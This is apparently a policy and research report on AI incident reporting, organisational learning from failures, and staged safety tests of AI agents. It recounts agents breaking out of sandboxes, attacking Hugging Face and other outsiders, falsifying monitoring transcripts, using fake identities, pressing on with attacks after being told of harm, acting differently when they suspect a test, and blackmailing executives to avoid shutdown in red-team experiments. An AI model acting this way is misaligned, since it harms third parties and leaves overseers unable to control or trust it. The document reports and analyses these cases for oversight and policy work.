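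Who receives a report affects what people are willing to say. A regulator can order a company to make changes, but the company may fear a penalty. Regulators may also be reluctant to invite reports that make their own supervision look poor. A body without such powers, like NASA, gets franker reports but has to persuade others to act on them. Having many recipients is also a problem. American companies face at least 45 federal requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, across 22 agencies. The US Coast Guard avoids this for oil spills and similar emergencies by running a single contact point that forwards each report to the right agency.

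A reporting system also needs a clear definition of what people should report. Near misses are much more common than serious harm, up to 300 times as common by one medical estimate that Wei and Heim cite. A system limited to serious harm therefore misses most of the evidence. A vague definition makes it easier for companies to evade reporting. When American car-safety officials asked manufacturers for documents about defects without saying clearly which ones they meant, manufacturers denied that the faults concerned safety. One later recalled cars for the same fault that the officials had identified.

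Protection can mean keeping a reporter's name secret, barring courts from using the report, or reducing penalties. In a survey of healthcare staff, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. If reports are fully anonymous, investigators cannot ask follow-up questions. ASRS avoids this problem by keeping the reporter's name just long enough for an analyst to call.

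These choices depend on what the system is for. Investigators trying to learn from a failure need people to volunteer facts that nobody else knows, including embarrassing ones, while officials trying to hold companies responsible need names and evidence that will stand up in court. If officials use a voluntary report to punish someone, other people will stop sending reports. Wei and Heim find that systems rarely serve both purposes, and suggest that a government that wants both may have to build separate systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

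Punishment may still be useful, though. Wei and Heim cite a study of American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

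### What the laws require

By December 2026, reporting duties for the most capable AI models were in force under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and those under New York's RAISE Act were about to begin. The AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice spells out the duties for these general-purpose models, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply.

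| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after tampering with or theft of a model, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Covered only through the deception clause | In force since January 2026 |
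| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | State Department of Financial Services | As in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | Not covered | Duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
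| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Serious incidents; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | As above, with 5 days for cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

California's threshold is very high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single event. None of the 2026 break-ins came close to that scale. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues point out that such a clause determines whether a company has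 to report an event before the harm occurs.

A company that fails to report in California risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If it puts the chance of discovery at 20%, the expected fine is at most $200,000, which is small compared with the cost of the lawsuits that a candid report might encourage. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, which may make companies more candid but also keeps other developers from reading them. From 2027, the state will publish only an annual summary without names.

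The EU's code sets more sensible deadlines. A developer sends a short first report within days, adds updates at least every four weeks, and delivers a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This addresses the Frontier Model Forum's warning in May 2026 that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if meeting them depends on already knowing the root cause. Staged reporting would also have suited the Medicare case, in which OpenAI waited to finish its analysis before telling anyone in Australia. But the first report goes to EU officials, so a victim outside Europe might still hear nothing.

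### The Hugging Face incident under these laws

The attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of these duties. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

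Most of California's definition clearly does not cover the incident. Agents had attacked a company without human direction, but nobody was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The deception clause is harder to apply. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified at least 96 transcripts, which are among the records a developer relies on to monitor its models. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, and it is doubtful that a hacking test counts as one "designed to elicit" false records. The clause also requires that the deception demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer's own lawyer would be the first to judge this, and a cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude that it did not, because the falsifications the investigators found were small tests.

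New York's law would probably have given the same result if it had been in force, because it uses the same definition. Its shorter deadline makes no difference to an event below the threshold.

The EU's rules covered the incident, but GovAI notes that they do not require an independent external investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The EU authorities could therefore know about the attack while another developer with the same kind of package server had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish.

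### Should companies have to report near misses?

GovAI wants lawmakers to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, when most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Investigators would then no longer need a developer's invitation.

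GovAI also recommends that the rules specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it. Transluce, for example, could not say with confidence who ran the agents that tried to hack a Canadian government archive. GovAI proposes trial "safe harbours" that would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. Finally, it recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure, having someone check that they carry out the plan, and sharing the lessons with the whole industry.

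Aviation rules combine safe harbours with compulsory investigations, although the two might seem to conflict because a company will hesitate to admit failures to people who can demand its files. The FAA does not use a pilot's report as evidence, but it can act on what it learns elsewhere, and the protection does not cover accidents. A law on AI could likewise protect a developer's early warning while investigators gather their own evidence about anything that did serious harm.

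The Frontier Model Forum argues for leaving near misses to voluntary channels. It worries that companies would share less if reporting were mandatory. It also argues that broad definitions would bury important reports under trivial ones, and that companies would interpret vague definitions differently, making their reports impossible to compare.

The volume of reports is a problem, but a manageable one. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 408 reports per working day in 2023, and its analysts screened every one. An automated monitor at an AI developer could raise far more alerts, so it would not be sensible for a law to require a report of each. The objection that definitions are vague is a reason to write a precise one, and the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 made a start by defining "control near miss". H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June, would define a wider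 range of terms and set out a path to federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

The case for voluntary reporting is weaker than the Forum suggests. ASRS succeeds partly because pilots gain something definite by reporting, and the railway scheme shows that few companies may join when they see little benefit. In the Irregular cases, Google confirmed its break-ins only after a newspaper asked. Voluntary channels make sense for odd behaviour that nobody can yet define, but an agent's escape from its sandbox is easier to define, and a rule could require reporting it even when it has hurt no one.

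The reporting deadline would matter as much as the definition. OpenAI's responders discovered the agents' misuse of the package server on 27 June. If that misuse had been a reportable near miss, a 15-day limit like California's would have expired on 12 July, the second day of the attack, and a 72-hour limit like New York's on 30 June. Nobody could have warned Hugging Face on 30 June, because nobody knew where the agents would go, but an official who had the report could have asked OpenAI whether the run was still going.

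## Do organisations learn from failures, near misses and other firms' accidents?

A report to an official prevents failures only if somebody then changes how the organisation works. Researchers have tried to measure how often that happens, mostly in fields that count their failures carefully, such as space launches, airlines and surgery. They usually count an organisation as having learned from a certain kind of event if failures become rarer afterwards and nothing else seems to explain the improvement.

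### Failed launches and successful ones

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined whether orbital rocket launches were less likely to fail when the organisation had more past successes or more past failures. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. Organisations also learned more from large failures than from small ones.

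One possible reason is that organisations investigate failures more thoroughly than successes. In October 2002, foam from the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank hit one of its boosters during launch. Atlantis returned safely and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam hit Columbia's wing, and all seven crew members died. A commission then went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. A big inquiry also tends to produce redesigned parts and written rules, which may be why its lessons last. After a success, much of what people learned may leave with them when they change jobs.

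The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out that launch failures are high profile and hard to conceal. This makes launches well suited to research on how organisations learn from failure. But an organisation that keeps failing may lose its funding and stop launching. Those with many recorded failures would then partly be the ones that recovered, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much organisations learn from failure.

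### How random data can look like learning

A more serious problem is that the usual calculation can show learning where there is none. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) asked why researchers who watched organisations closely had mostly found little learning from failure, while those with large data sets had found a lot. They simulated records of 1,000 attempts, each with a fixed 1% chance of failing, so there was no learning to find. Then they applied the usual method, which relates each outcome to the running totals of earlier successes and failures. In most of these records, earlier failures appeared to make later ones less likely, and the result was statistically significant.

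To see why, we can group the attempts by how many failures came before them. Each group, except possibly the last, is a run of successes that ends in one failure. Within a group, the failure therefore always comes when the total of successes is highest, so successes appear to raise the risk. Because the true risk never changes, failures must appear to lower it to offset this rise.

Bennett and Snyder then studied American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. With the usual method, each earlier death at a transplant centre seemed to reduce the next patient's risk by about 0.17 percentage points. In random data built to resemble the transplants, the apparent reduction was about 0.35 points.

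They also tried a simpler test on about 111,600 transplants, comparing each one with the transplant before it at the same centre. About 1.1% of patients died within a day. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher, not lower. Deaths two to ten transplants earlier made no clear difference. This test can detect only fast learning. Ten transplants took a centre about three months on average, so the test would miss a change in procedure made after a six-month review.

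Bennett and Snyder stress that they have not refuted the earlier studies, which vary in their details. But Madsen and Desai used running totals of both successes and failures, and their main finding is in the direction the error would produce. Their comparison of how fast knowledge fades relies on the same totals. The launch study is therefore weak evidence that organisations learn more from failure than from success. According to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, the committee that gave Bennett and Snyder the award concluded that qualitative studies are more informative here than large samples, unless researchers correct the problem. That is a reason to take detailed histories such as Vaughan's seriously, even though each covers only one organisation.

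### Accidents with mixed causes

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) recounts an airline executive's description of two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked further and found that the pilot and the mechanics had all been hurrying, in a company that prized on-time departures. If both accidents had involved de-icing, the airline might only have retrained its pilots.

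Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether such variety helps airlines in general, using accidents and less serious incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and calculated an index of variety:

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0, and one with four causes from four categories scores ln 4, or 1.39. The researchers compared each airline's variety over the previous three years with its accident and incident rate in the current year, which averaged 4.07 per 100,000 departures. Their main analysis covered 1,781 airline-years.

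An increase of one standard deviation in the variety within events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about a fifth of the average. The same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer, about two fifths of the average. Airlines learned much less from repetition. Having had more events with a given cause did not reduce later events with that cause, except among events with only one cause.

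The main weakness is that the number of recorded causes depends on how hard people looked for them. An airline that helps investigators dig deeper may have more recorded causes and fewer later accidents, even if it learns nothing from the variety of causes. Bennett and Snyder include this study among those that used a method like the faulty one. But their criticism applies less strongly here than to the launch study, because the main finding concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of failures, and because the study used a three-year window, which is close to the remedy they propose.

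The benefit also appeared mainly at specialist airlines, which fly few types of aircraft. The major carriers seemed to learn from the experience of the whole industry instead. Haunschild and Sullivan measured that experience by the total miles all airlines had flown. Both that total and the quality of the technology rose every year, so it is hard to separate their effects. Airlines do not always learn from each other. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them.

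AI developers could copy the method with little effort by reviewing different kinds of incidents together. Anthropic did something similar when it grouped incidents involving a visa form, a paywall and a restricted browsing tool under the heading "persistence".

### A surgeon's own failures and those of colleagues

In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) followed 71 Massachusetts surgeons who were taking up a new form of bypass surgery, performed while the heart is still beating. The data cover 6,516 operations between October 1999 and September 2009. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital, and they adjusted for age, other illnesses, the hospital and the date. Converting their results into odds gives the following changes for each earlier operation.

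| Earlier operation | Change in the next patient's odds of dying | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's own failure | 19% higher | Significant at the 5% level |
| Surgeon's own success | 0.7% lower | Significant at the 5% level |
| Colleague's failure at the same hospital | 3.5% lower | Significant only at the 10% level |
| Colleague's success at the same hospital | Almost none | Not significant |

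Surgeons still improved with practice, because failures were rare. At a death rate of about 3%, a surgeon has roughly 32 successes for every failure. Together, those 33 operations lower the odds of death by about 6%.

KC and colleagues explain the contrast by how people assign blame. A surgeon who loses a patient tends to blame bad luck or a hard case, and so sees little reason to change. When a colleague loses a patient, the same surgeon is more likely to suspect a mistake and try to avoid it. The data fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because they don't record what the surgeons thought. In a further calculation, a surgeon's own failures stopped predicting worse results after about 275 successes, which is three times the number of operations the average surgeon performed during the study.

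The error that Bennett and Snyder found would make a surgeon's own failures look helpful, so it cannot by itself explain why they looked harmful. They may have looked harmful because some surgeons took on sicker patients over time. KC and colleagues found no link between a surgeon's earlier failures and the measured risk of later patients, but they acknowledge that unmeasured risks could have changed. The result for failures by a surgeon's colleagues is also too weak statistically to support much of a conclusion by itself.

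The effect of failure may also change over time. *The effect of failure on performance over time* examined 4,306 heart operations at one large European hospital, using the length of patients' stay to measure quality. Quality fell soon after a patient died but improved in the long term, and the initial drop was smaller in teams whose members knew one another well.

Failures at other hospitals had no measurable effect on the Massachusetts surgeons. KC and colleagues tested this to rule out other explanations, but the result is also discouraging evidence about learning between organisations. A surgeon may hear the important details of a death at their own hospital informally from colleagues, but may learn of a death elsewhere only as a statistic, if at all.

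### When a near miss is reassuring

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether a lucky escape makes people more careful. Participants directed a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on or wait when a dust storm threatened. All were told the chance that the storm would cripple the rover, and some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Those people were more likely to drive on. The same probability of damage felt less dangerous to them, although they did not estimate a lower probability than the others did.

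This result calls for caution, mainly because losing a simulated rover has no real consequences, but also because the participants already knew the odds. Outside a laboratory, people usually have to estimate the odds, so a safe passage gives them real, though often weak, evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager cannot tell whether a storm wrecks a rover 40% of the time or 5%. The chance of three safe passages is 22% at the higher risk and 86% at the lower one, so seeing three should raise the manager's odds in favour of the lower figure about fourfold. It is a mistake to relax after safe passages if the risk is already known, or if the passages were safe for reasons that no longer hold.

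In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that the way earlier storms were described had a large effect on the precautions people took against hurricanes. People who heard only that the storms had done no damage took fewer precautions. This complacency disappeared when the account included a sign of how close the harm had come, such as a fallen tree. The same storm can be accurately described as a disaster that did not happen or as one that almost did, an ambiguity March, Sproull and Tamuz had already noted in near-collisions between aircraft.

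Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar pattern in American airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses whose danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. This study gives more reason than the surgical one to think that firms learn from each other's accidents, perhaps because an air crash makes headlines and leads to a public report.

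In the invented case of the agent that tried an expired administrator's password, an engineer might write "login refused, no data affected", and a manager would take it as proof that the access controls work. Another engineer might write "agent tried to use an administrator's password, and only the expiry date stopped it". To choose between these descriptions, the engineer has to establish what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again. A rule that blocks every credential the agent was not issued would stop the next attempt as well. If only the expiry date stopped the agent, a password on another machine might still work.

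AI agents complete so many tasks without trouble that people have many chances to become complacent. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that repeated satisfactory use can raise people's reliance on a system faster than the evidence justifies, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it. They call this gap "calibration debt". They present no measurements of their own, but their argument fits what Dillon and Tinsley observed.

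### Why the better ward may report more errors

The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson set out to show that well-run hospital teams make fewer medication errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared eight units in two hospitals, using a survey of how well each team worked together and about six months of data on medication errors. The highest recorded error rate was about ten times the lowest. To her surprise, the units with better leadership and working relations tended to have more recorded errors.

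She suspected that these teams were more willing to talk about mistakes. An observer who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then visited the units and judged how openly staff discussed errors. The more open units mostly had higher recorded error rates. In the others, nurses feared blame and kept mistakes to themselves, so the errors were harder to find.

Edmondson's study shows that ranking the units by recorded errors could easily have put them in the wrong order, and that punishing the unit with the highest count might have taught the others not to report theirs. It does not prove that the open units were safer, because it covered only eight units and nobody knew how many errors each had really made.

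The same caution applies to rankings of AI companies. By a simple count, Anthropic would look worse than Google because it has disclosed more cases, though Google confirmed its own only after a newspaper asked. A long list does not prove that a company is careful either, because if regulators or customers started to reward disclosure, a company could publish dozens of trivial events and stay silent about a serious one.

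Outsiders can compare companies more fairly by checking how many independently discovered incidents each had already logged than by counting blog posts about incidents. Suppose researchers find ten cases in which a company's agents left traces on other people's websites, and the company can show that it had already logged eight. It is then probably catching around 80% of incidents of that kind. A rival that had logged only two of ten would have a much more serious problem, even if it had published fewer incidents. The estimate is rough with only ten cases, and it will be too high if a company notices mainly the same conspicuous cases that outsiders do.

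### What carries over to AI developers

Haunschild and Sullivan's statistical model fitted the data best when the weight given to a past event fell by a third each year. Developers may replace an AI model within weeks, so lessons about how one model behaves could become outdated much sooner. Lessons about the environment a model runs in should last longer. For example, a test of whether a sandbox is really cut off from the internet is just as useful for the next model.

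Causes are also harder to identify. Schulze, Barlow and Angus note in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the quantitative evidence for learning from failure comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. It is much less certain whether organisations learn when failures are common and their causes ambiguous. Training is closer to this, because reward hacking is common and OpenAI could only tentatively explain why its GPT-4o update was sycophantic. Sandbox failures are more like the settings already studied, since engineers can trace the route an agent took.

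The small number of developers makes learning hard to measure even where it occurs. Anthropic found that six of the 141,006 runs it first reviewed had broken into real organisations. Suppose it now changes its training and reviews the same number of similar runs. Even if nothing had improved, it would find three or fewer break-ins about 15% of the time, so an apparent halving would be weak evidence of improvement. It would find none only about 0.25% of the time, if the six runs were independent. But they involved only three organisations. If they count as three events, the chance of finding none by luck is 5%. They also came from a single faulty test scenario, and if they count as one event for that reason, the chance is 37%.

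There are a few direct observations of how developers responded to the events of 2026, but none includes failure rates from before and after the response. OpenAI's repair of its package server in July kept agents off the internet for only about two days, whereas OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own break-ins. This resembles the surgeons' pattern, in which people learn more from others' failures than from their own, although OpenAI had two days to learn and Anthropic had nine, and Anthropic was responding to a front-page attack rather than a server fault. A fairer comparison would follow several developers for years and include the number of agent runs at each.

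Organisations may learn more from larger failures, as Madsen and Desai found, but relying on them to learn means accepting greater losses. In *Learning From Failed Attempts*, Morgan reports Madsen's advice to learn from smaller, less damaging mistakes.

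## Can developers learn by causing failures on purpose?

Developers can stage failures instead of waiting for small mistakes to happen. They cause a failure on purpose in a test and study it while it does little harm. This makes most sense when the first failure outside a test could do more harm than anyone would accept. It also helps with rare failures, because a developer who knows which conditions provoke one can set them up and repeat the test hundreds of times.

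The company in the invented case could have staged this failure before its agent deleted any records. An engineer could have put a fake administrator password on an isolated copy of the machine and run the agent there 50 times with expired access. If the agent had submitted the password in 12 of those runs, the company would have discovered the failure mode in an afternoon. The same case illustrates four ways to stage a failure.

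| Method | In the invented case | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a failure | Block the agent and leave a dummy password within reach | Whether the failure can happen, and how often under those conditions |
| Training a model to have a flaw | Reward a copy of the agent for using passwords it finds, then give it other tasks | Whether a suspected cause is enough to produce the failure |
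| Auditing for a planted flaw | Give that copy to investigators without telling them what is wrong with it | Whether their methods can find such a flaw |
| Response drill | Set off the alarm one night without warning | How quickly the people on duty understand it and stop the agent |

Red-teaming and deliberate training teach developers about models, while audits and drills mainly test the people who investigate and supervise them.

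### A test that ended in blackmail

In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a red-teaming experiment on 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model managing email for a fictional company read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models almost no other way to avoid the shutdown, so these figures do not measure how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary office use.

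Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, hardly ever behaved this way in the same kind of test. But the model often wrote that such scenarios looked like tests, so its better score could reflect better behaviour, recognition of the test, or both.

### Training a flaw in, and searching for one

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of it in which the only way to finish the task was to attack a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic made the break-ins easy because it wanted to measure the models' willingness to attack rather than their skill. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking carried it out in 38% of runs.

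This is good evidence that training a model to cheat can make it more willing to attack outsiders. It doesn't show that this is why OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, since other kinds of training might have the same effect. The zeros for the ordinary models also don't rule out a low rate of attacks. Anthropic's error bar for the 38% runs from about 26% to 52%, which suggests roughly 50 runs. If Anthropic ran each ordinary model equally often, a model that attacks in up to 6% of runs could have shown no attacks. Even a rate that low would matter among as many agents as OpenAI was running in July.

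In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's flaw without being told what it was. They trained the model to do whatever automated scorers were said to overrate, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this aim. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and search its training data found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

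The result suggests that outside investigators need much more access than a chat window provides, but four teams are weak evidence. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team without the extra access. Investigators looking for a planted flaw also know that there is something to find, while nobody knows that about a new model.

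A response drill can be much simpler, because its main purpose may be to measure how long staff take to respond. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's staff took more than five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the runs. Nine days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ended all its runs within an hour of an alert. A company that measures its response time in a drill can shorten it before a real agent gets loose.

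### The 122 runs of July 2026

The AISI alert concerned a test that was harming outsiders. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of these runs, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in 9 of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models had 44 runs between them and took none.

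In the worst case, Mythos 5 used fake identities against a software maintainer, but the attempt failed because a human reviewer refused the malicious code. AISI has found no real-world harm from these cases, although some actions had limited effects. It acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that people's vigilance rather than any technical barrier prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards to measure their full ability. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Such mistakes cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

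The accounts of the instructions are hard to reconcile. AISI wrote that nobody had specifically told the agent not to use the open internet in this way or to avoid deceiving people. Henrys reports in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities* that OpenAI said the prompt had forbidden both of its agent's actions. Perhaps the prompt banned some uses of the internet and not others.

AISI concluded that testers should assume a capable model may go beyond its task, and should limit in advance what it can reach. The institute now requires a reason for granting internet access, which had been the default in such tests. It is also checking that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. In July, its general security monitoring detected the traffic only afterwards.

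Stricter limits make a model's behavior harder for testers to interpret, because a model that cannot reach the real internet has more evidence that everything around it is fake.

### From the stage to the world

The July runs allow an unusual check on staged tests, because researchers later tested some of the same models in simulations. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), used 100 simulated hacking challenges. Anthropic simulated a hacking task and jobs that an agent could not finish inside its sandbox.

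| Simulated test | What counts as a failure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 100 hacking challenges | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% | 8% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Anthropic, hacking task | Any severely harmful action | 82% | 39% | 31% | 33% |
| Anthropic, sandbox tasks | Trying to get out of the sandbox | 59% | 35% | 15% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was the worst model by a wide margin in both hacking simulations, as it was in the real runs. The results differ more for the newer models. Opus 5 fails about 30 times as often in Anthropic's hacking task as in AISI's, and Mythos 5.1 about 100 times as often. This is partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action as failures, including faking an identity. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, which it warns probably raises the rates. The failure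 rates in these tests therefore depend on the test design as well as the model.

Models went beyond their task less often in the real runs than in AISI's simulation. Mythos 5 did so in 21% of real runs and 60% of simulated ones, even though AISI counted any unsanctioned action in the real runs but only attempted deliveries in the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3% of real runs, which was a single run, and 7% of simulated ones. One likely reason for the gap is that each simulated challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the model started out stuck. The real runs also influenced one another, because later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left online. This kind of simulation is better for ranking models than for predicting how often they will fail.

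Järviniemi and colleagues learned more by replaying the worst run with altered information. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code, edited this summary, and let the task continue in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

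Evidence of harm therefore changed Mythos 5's answers much more than its actions, while a direct prohibition changed its actions in most runs. Testers should write explicit limits into the task, but the prohibition failed in 3 of 25 runs, which is far too often for it to replace a barrier. Developers also should not test a model only by asking what it would do. If they had asked Mythos 5 whether it would attack a real person, they would have received a reassuring answer.

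Anthropic restarted the run from the same point with Mythos 5 and three other models, as Kumari summarises in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and the other models did so in between 0% and 13%.

### Contrived scenes and suspicious models

Testers have accidentally created conditions that critics of staged tests call artificial. OpenAI gave its agents tasks with no solution, and AISI's faulty prompt made an agent believe that its task had no solution either. Such tasks are evidently quite common as mistakes, even if they are contrived when a researcher writes them on purpose. The common objection that nobody would meet a staged situation at work has some force against the blackmail scenario, since none of the incidents in the Associated Press timeline of July to October 2026 involved blackmail.

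The objection that models may recognise a test is harder to answer, because recognition can push the results either way. A model may attack more freely because it thinks its targets are fake, which leads testers to overestimate the danger, or it may behave better than usual because it thinks it is being examined, which leads them to underestimate it. Lynch and colleagues saw the second effect in 2025, when Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

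In Anthropic's simulated hacking task, Mythos 5 never did anything severely harmful while stating that both the systems and the people were real. They were in fact simulated, but that doesn't excuse the model, because in July it had said the same about a real maintainer. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether he was real, it often gave worthless reasons for doubting it. In 90% of its answers it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. In 12% it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, though it had been released in June 2026. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

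They recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says that it is in a simulation. This seems right, since models can also say this outside tests, and OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. The recommendation does not help when a model that suspects a test behaves well. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its simulated challenges. Newer Claude models did this much more often, and AISI cannot say whether they attacked less because their training was better or because they recognised the test.

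GPT-6 Astra, an extreme case, stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main replay analysis. Its 32% rate of attempted attacks in the 100 challenges is still worrying, because the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

### Warnings from earlier tests

AISI had already had a warning of its own. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an AISI study of hacking tests that apparently came out shortly before the July runs. All five models cheated, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI had misconfigured one task so that it had no solution, and a model given that task used an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. This was an accident rather than a failure staged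 for study, but it combined an impossible task with internet access, as some of the July runs did. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and has since admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Before the break-ins, Anthropic had seen milder warning signs in tests. Claude Fable 5, for example, had justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical. But Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. In the system card it published with Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Later, targeted tests found Mythos 5 about twice as likely as Opus 4.8 to do severe harm in one simulation, and more than seven times as likely to attempt an attack in another.

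A test that finds no problem can also be testing for the wrong failure. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. That result was useful, but it had no bearing on whether a model would invent people to deceive a programmer. Apparently, no one had staged a failure like the false tip to the Philadelphia police before it happened.

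In these cases the real incident did more to change precautions than any test before it. Anthropic has since added three new scenarios to its standard pre-release tests, including the hacking task with no permitted solution. OpenAI's decision in September to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that developers act on what they see before release. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company cited unauthorised behaviour. But the decision came after two months of public incidents, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have done the same in the spring.

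### Training against a staged failure

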